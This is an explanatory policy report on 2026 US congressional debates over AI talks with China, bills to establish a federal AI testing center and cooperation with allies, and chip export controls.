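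James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat in the House, argues from China's self-interest. On November 5, two days after the midterms, he said that the Chinese Communist Party does not want "rogue AI agents hacking their systems" any more than Americans do (Robles and DiMolfetta, 2026, *Ongoing AI dialogue with China is necessary in coming Congress*). This is a good argument for cooperating on accidents and on systems that escape control. It is weaker for AI that a government deliberately uses to attack another country's computers, because the two countries' interests conflict there.

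### The Beijing summit and the split within each party

The administration was already planning limited talks when Banks wrote his letter. Bessent said on May 14 that the US and Chinese delegations were discussing AI guardrails and would set up a protocol of best practices to keep powerful models away from "non-state bad actors" (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*).

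Official statements do not support some accounts that the May summit produced a signed AI pact. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) covers Boeing aircraft, beef, soybeans, and new boards for trade and investment, but does not mention AI. On May 19 a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said that the two leaders had "agreed to hold dialogue between the two governments" on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The two governments had not yet agreed on any best practices.

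Even so, the United States and China had not held official talks on AI safety for two years. The last dialogue took place in May 2024, under Biden, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, in the newsletter aisafetychina. Bessent counted the planned AI talks among the summit's three most important achievements, so it is rather strange that the White House fact sheet doesn't mention them.

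Reactions in the Senate did not follow party lines. Semafor quoted three senators after the summit:

| Senator | View of the planned talks | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| James Lankford, Republican of Oklahoma | Supportive | The two leading AI countries need to discuss limits so that there is "some kind of international agreement" |
| Andy Kim, Democrat of New Jersey | Open, but wanted details | The two most powerful countries need a baseline relationship, and AI worries him |
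| Richard Blumenthal, Democrat of Connecticut | Wary | China may not be a trustworthy partner, and talks would probably involve theft of intellectual property |

Lankford went further than his party's usual position by wanting an agreement as well as talks. Blumenthal's doubts about China were similar to Banks's, but Banks was more willing to approve limited talks.

Many Democrats distrusted Trump's handling of China as well as China itself. On May 15, ten Senate Foreign Relations Democrats welcomed the plan to discuss keeping advanced models from non-state actors, but warned that the talks "cannot serve as a Trojan Horse for technological surrender". They were worried because the administration had allowed sales of advanced AI chips to Chinese companies such as Alibaba and Tencent, which the senators said have direct ties to the Chinese military. They wanted export controls strictly enforced.

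Van Hollen and Duckworth signed that statement four months before they asked for a formal agreement with China. The two positions are compatible because export controls restrict what China can buy, while a safety agreement would restrict what both countries do. They could still conflict in a negotiation, because China opposes the controls and might ask for looser ones in return for accepting safety rules. Warren took both positions on September 23, when she signed Van Hollen's letter and joined Kim and the Senate Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, at a news conference in favor of tighter chip controls. She argued that Congress should set export policy by law and not leave it to talks with China, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). Such a law would prevent negotiators from offering China looser chip controls.

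### The Washington summit

Some Republicans also wanted Trump to make progress on AI in September. The Problem Solvers Caucus (2026), a bipartisan House group, announced a letter to him on September 24 from its leaders, Democrat Tom Suozzi of New York and Republican Brian Fitzpatrick of Pennsylvania, and its working group on AI. They called for stronger coordination with China on AI safety, including testing and incident reporting, and for clear consequences for using AI to attack American critical infrastructure. Fitzpatrick supported some of the measures in the Democratic letters, though the announcement did not mention a pause.

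Senator Roger Wicker of Mississippi, the Republican chairman of the Armed Services Committee, said he would have advised against inviting Xi to such a lavish welcome. He still hoped the leaders would make some progress on AI, ABC News reported. Steve Daines, a Montana Republican, praised the meeting, while Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, accused Trump of "giving away the store to China", according to IANS's *Trump-Xi summit triggers US Senate clash* (2026). Wyden's complaint was mainly about trade, so a Democrat could share it and also criticize Trump for attempting too little on AI.

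The summit produced more on AI than the one in Beijing had. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reports that the governments agreed to set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the "next round" in November, and a channel for communicating about AI-related incidents. The phrase suggests that they counted an earlier meeting as the first round. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) had described plans to hold the first such talks under the Trump administration before Xi's visit.

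The American account is the same on the main points but uses different terms. The White House called the meetings the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said they would take place by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). It also said that Trump and Xi had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Trump prefers this term for AI in general, so the dialogue's title does not mean that the two countries had adopted Sanders's proposal to ban superintelligence. The two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

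The incident channel closely matches one of the four aims in the House letter of September 18, but the letter may not have influenced it, since the two governments had been preparing talks for months. The Chinese announcement did not include the testing standards, verification or mutual pause that Van Hollen's group had wanted Trump to pursue.

Trump accepted the dialogue days after rejecting international control of AI at the United Nations. The two positions are consistent because the dialogue creates no body with authority over American companies. Democrats could see it as a first step toward an agreement with enforceable rules, but Republicans such as Banks could support it as long as it stays limited.

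## Bills for a federal AI testing center and cooperation with allies

Any agreement on AI safety, with China or with allies, would need officials able to measure what an AI model can do. In the US government, much of this work falls to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in NIST that exists only by executive decision. Several bills would establish it in law, and most of them also deal with how it should work with other governments.

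### An office without a law behind it

The Biden administration announced the office in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Other governments, including those of Britain, Japan, Canada and Singapore, set up similar institutes, and in November 2024 nine countries and the European Union formed a network of them. Late that year the American and British institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before the companies released them. Joint testing needs no treaty, and it helps each government trust the other's results. It can also spare a company from having the same model put through two different sets of tests.

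FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* notes that Congress has never formally authorized the office. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick could therefore rename it in June 2025 without a vote. The new name reflected the administration's move away from AI safety and toward rapid growth, according to Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill*.

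The office stayed in NIST and kept testing models that companies volunteered, but Lutnick also changed its foreign role. He told it to evaluate the AI systems of America's adversaries, guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology, and help ensure American dominance of international standards. The office still dealt with other governments, but partly to resist their rules. Britain had already replaced "safety" with "security" in the name of its institute that February, so the office's name was not much of an obstacle to working together.

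### The Future of AI Innovation Act

Republican Senators Todd Young and Marsha Blackburn and Democratic Senators Maria Cantwell and John Hickenlooper introduced the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3952) on February 26, 2026. The bill would give NIST 90 days to establish a center with almost the same name as CAISI. The center would help companies and federal agencies develop voluntary best practices for assessing AI systems.

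The bill lists 17 functions for the center, two of which involve other countries. The center would work with allies to build testbeds, which are facilities for running tests that others can repeat. It would also coordinate with its foreign counterparts to make research and testing standards compatible. The other 15 functions include safeguards against the use of AI to develop chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, ways to detect AI-generated content, and a list of occupations that need more training.

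The center would get no new enforcement powers, and companies would choose what to show it. Only the company and the center could see material that the company considers confidential. Read literally, this rule would stop the center from sharing such material with Britain's institute. A company that wanted both governments to test an unreleased model would then have to give each of them access directly.

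A separate part of the bill says the head of NIST "shall seek to form alliances or coalitions with like-minded governments" to support standards that private companies take the lead in writing. The partners would share research and cybersecurity practices, and NIST would try to get international organizations to adopt American technical standards. NIST would also argue for approaches to AI governance that promote innovation and counter the influence of adversaries. The sponsors evidently do not object to international AI governance as long as the United States and its allies shape it.

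The conditions for joining are fairly demanding. Partner countries must:

- have a high level of scientific and technological advancement
- support transparency, openness and consensus in international standard-setting
- have adequate safety standards, risk management and protection for intellectual property
- develop and coordinate export controls and measures to keep research secure

Britain and Japan would probably qualify. Kenya, a founding member of the 2024 network, might struggle to meet the first condition, though the bill lets the United States work with emerging economies separately.

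The bill bars China by name from joining until the US Trade Representative finds, in an annual report to Congress, that China is meeting the commitments it made on entering the World Trade Organization in 2001. These reports have criticized China's record for years, so in practice the bar would last a long time. If the Trade Representative ever made that finding, senior officials, including the secretaries of commerce, energy and state, would have to explain to Congress why working with China served national security. They would also have to assess the risk of losing technology, address human rights, and judge whether they could monitor whether China kept its promises, but they would not need a vote of approval from Congress.

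This is a strange test for a partner in AI, because China could open its models to rigorous safety testing and still fail because of its industrial subsidies. But the exclusion applies only to the alliance, not to direct talks between the U.S. and Chinese governments, so Cantwell could sponsor this bill and also sign the Van Hollen letter in September.

The Senate referred the bill to the Commerce Committee. Ted Cruz, the committee's chairman, decides whether it gets a vote there, and he opposed the bill's predecessor.

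### Cruz's objections in 2024

The same four senators introduced the first version in 2024, when Democrats controlled the Senate and Cantwell chaired the Commerce Committee. It would have authorized the AI Safety Institute under its original name. Roger Wicker, another Republican, also backed it, according to the committee's *Commerce Committee Passes Bipartisan Bill to Ensure U.S. Leads Global AI Innovation*. The committee approved the bill on July 31, 2024, by voice vote, which leaves no record of how each senator voted.

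Cruz argued against the bill that day. He said it "codifies a radical AI Safety Institute", according to the government technology news site MeriTalk, and complained that it took over powers President Biden had given NIST by executive order. He offered several amendments to weaken the order, and the committee rejected them.

His opening statement, in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*, was mostly about regulatory capture, in which companies gain control of the rules meant to restrain them. He argued that wealthy AI companies exaggerate the dangers of their products, place former employees in government to write rules, and then applaud the rules because they keep out competitors. He called the existential dangers of AI "all theoretical" and warned that the rules would drive innovation to China.

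Regulatory capture is a reasonable worry about a licensing system, since a large company can afford compliance lawyers and a startup often cannot. It is a weaker objection to a voluntary testing bill, because a startup could skip the tests. Cruz's objection would be stronger if customers or courts came to treat voluntary standards as a minimum, because small companies would then have to pay to meet them. The 2026 bill carries the same risk.

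Cruz was open to some work on international standards. He praised as "sensible" a bill from Blackburn and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, to address China's influence in the organizations that set them. He also accepted that cybersecurity weaknesses in AI were a risk Congress could guard against.

The sponsors had hoped to attach the 2024 bill to the annual defense bill, but it was left out after Cruz and a few other Republicans resisted, Axios reported. The 2026 text addresses some of Cruz's complaints. It drops the word "safety" from the center's name and directs officials to consider the priorities in President Trump's AI Action Plan when they choose which federal data to improve. But the center would still test models and work with allies, which was the main purpose of the earlier bill.

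### The House proposals

On June 25, 2026, the House Science Committee voted 29 to 0 for the AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363), sponsored by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. The bill would write the government's AI testing office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), into law and change its name again, to the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

The June draft of the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) includes little on foreign cooperation. The director "may share information, collaborate, and participate in talent exchanges" with similar institutes abroad, except those in foreign adversaries, a legal category that covers China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The draft does not require the director to work with allies. Its provision is simpler than the Senate bill's, with no list of conditions for partners to meet.

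The committee's main difficulty was money. The bill authorizes $20 million a year, but Congress had provided up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Obernolte called $20 million "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the limit on how many technical experts the center could hire under special rules, which the June draft set at 15. These limits matter for cooperation abroad because a center with few experts has little to offer its partners.

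The committee added some duties for the center. One Democratic amendment would have it track progress toward AI that does AI research autonomously. Jim Banks also worried about this development when he wrote about talks with China.

Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had published a much larger draft earlier that month, the Great American AI Act. According to FedScoop, it would authorize $100 million a year for CAISI and form coalitions with like-minded governments, excluding China, much as the Senate bill would. The draft would also override many state laws on the development of frontier models. This makes the package harder to pass, because a lawmaker who wants a stronger CAISI may not want to give up state laws to get it.

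Ted Lieu's *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026) has the broadest list of possible partners. The testing center it proposes could work with international standards organizations, allied institutions and "multilateral organizations", which could include the United Nations. The bill's testing section does not expressly bar China, though it applies existing federal rules on research security. The bill would authorize only $10 million for the center, for one year. It would also provide $5 million over five years in grants to hold standards meetings in the United States, where American engineers could attend more cheaply.

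| Proposal | Work with other governments | China | Latest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of AI Innovation Act | Must seek alliances with like-minded governments | Excluded until it meets its trade commitments | Sent to the Senate Commerce Committee, February 2026 |
| AI Security and Innovation Act | May share information and exchange staff | Excluded as a foreign adversary | Approved by the House Science Committee, June 2026 |
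| Great American AI Act | Would form coalitions with like-minded governments | Excluded by name | Discussion draft, June 2026 |
| American Leadership in AI Act | May work with allies and multilateral organizations | No express bar in the part on testing | Bill text, April 2026 |

By September 17, none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

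### The AI Safety Board bill

All four proposals leave testing voluntary, or at least leave CAISI without the power to compel it. Agreement in the Senate is much harder to find on proposals that go further. In September 2026, Warner tried to pass a bill for an AI Safety Board by unanimous consent, which the Senate often uses to pass uncontroversial bills without a recorded vote. A single senator can block this by objecting, and Cruz did. Two other Warner bills, on health care cybersecurity and customer service at the tax agency, passed the Senate. Warner promised to keep pushing the AI bill, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026).

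One objection does not show how many Republicans would have voted against the board, but there are other signs that the Senate was stuck. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by September 29 and that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a joint bill before the election. The same day, House Speaker Mike Johnson joined AI executives at the White House and promised "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

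Some House Republicans are willing to go further than voluntary testing. In July, Obernolte and Scott Franklin of Florida proposed the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among the cosponsors. The bill takes up part of the Great American AI Act, according to Baeza Garcia (2026) in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. It would set requirements that vary with a developer's size, including independent audits and reports of serious incidents, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Not every Republican who works on AI shares Cruz's resistance, but he has had more power than most of them to stop a bill.

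### Chip exports and pressure on allies

Many lawmakers who disagree about testing agree on export controls for advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. These controls also involve allies, but put more pressure on them than cooperation on testing does. Republican senators Tom Cotton of Arkansas and Pete Ricketts of Nebraska have sponsored important export control bills.

Cotton's Chip Security Act responds to smuggling by Chinese buyers, who have obtained restricted American chips through companies in other countries. The bill would require exporters to ensure that advanced chips have a way to verify their location, and to tell the Commerce Department if they learn that chips have been diverted. One method is for a trusted server to send the chip a message and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply received within 10 milliseconds must have come from less than 1,500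 kilometers away. This can often show that a chip is not in the country where its buyer promised to keep it, though it is not precise enough to identify a building.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version of this bill by 42 votes to 0. Agreement is easier on smuggling than on AI safety because the bill enforces existing restrictions. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, has warned that building tracking or remote shutdown features into chips would create security weaknesses and damage trust in American technology. The bill requires location checks but not remote shutdown, though foreign customers might still dislike buying hardware that reports its location.

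Location checks could also help a future agreement with China by helping each side account for the other's chips, though they would not reveal what a chip was computing. China would have to accept the checks, and Chinese officials have already questioned Nvidia about possible tracking features.

Ricketts's bill, the MATCH Act, deals with the machines that make chips. American companies share this market with the Dutch company ASML, which makes the most advanced lithography machines for printing circuits onto silicon, and with Japanese companies that make other essential equipment. The Netherlands and Japan adopted export controls in 2023 after American pressure, but the three countries' rules do not match exactly, so Chinese chipmakers can sometimes buy equipment from Dutch or Japanese companies that American companies may not sell them.

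The MATCH Act would press allies to align their controls with America's. If they did not, the United States would extend its own rules to foreign equipment that relies on American parts or technology. Dutch and Japanese companies would then have to obey American restrictions that their own governments had declined to adopt. Cruz has accused European governments of trying to regulate inside the United States, and this bill would similarly apply American rules to companies in allied countries.

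There is a good argument for the MATCH Act's pressure on other governments. If American companies stop selling a machine to China and a foreign competitor sells it instead, the American companies lose the business and China still gets the machine. But the United States would be threatening some of the governments it wants as partners in testing and standards. The Future of AI Innovation Act would even make coordinated export controls a condition of joining its alliance. A country that resented the MATCH Act might agree to tighter controls but be less willing to cooperate on anything else.

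Supporters of chip controls have looked to the defense bill because Congress passes one every year. The House Armed Services Committee approved its fiscal 2027 version 44 to 12 on June 4, MeriTalk reported. Both chambers must agree on a final text, and in early December Congress was still weighing stricter chip controls for it.

Passing one chamber would not have guaranteed that the bills became law either. In 2025 the Senate included in its defense bill a proposal from Banks to make chip companies serve American buyers before Chinese ones, but negotiators dropped it from the final text that December. If negotiators leave out the Cotton and Ricketts bills this time, and Congress does not pass them separately, both will lapse on January 3.
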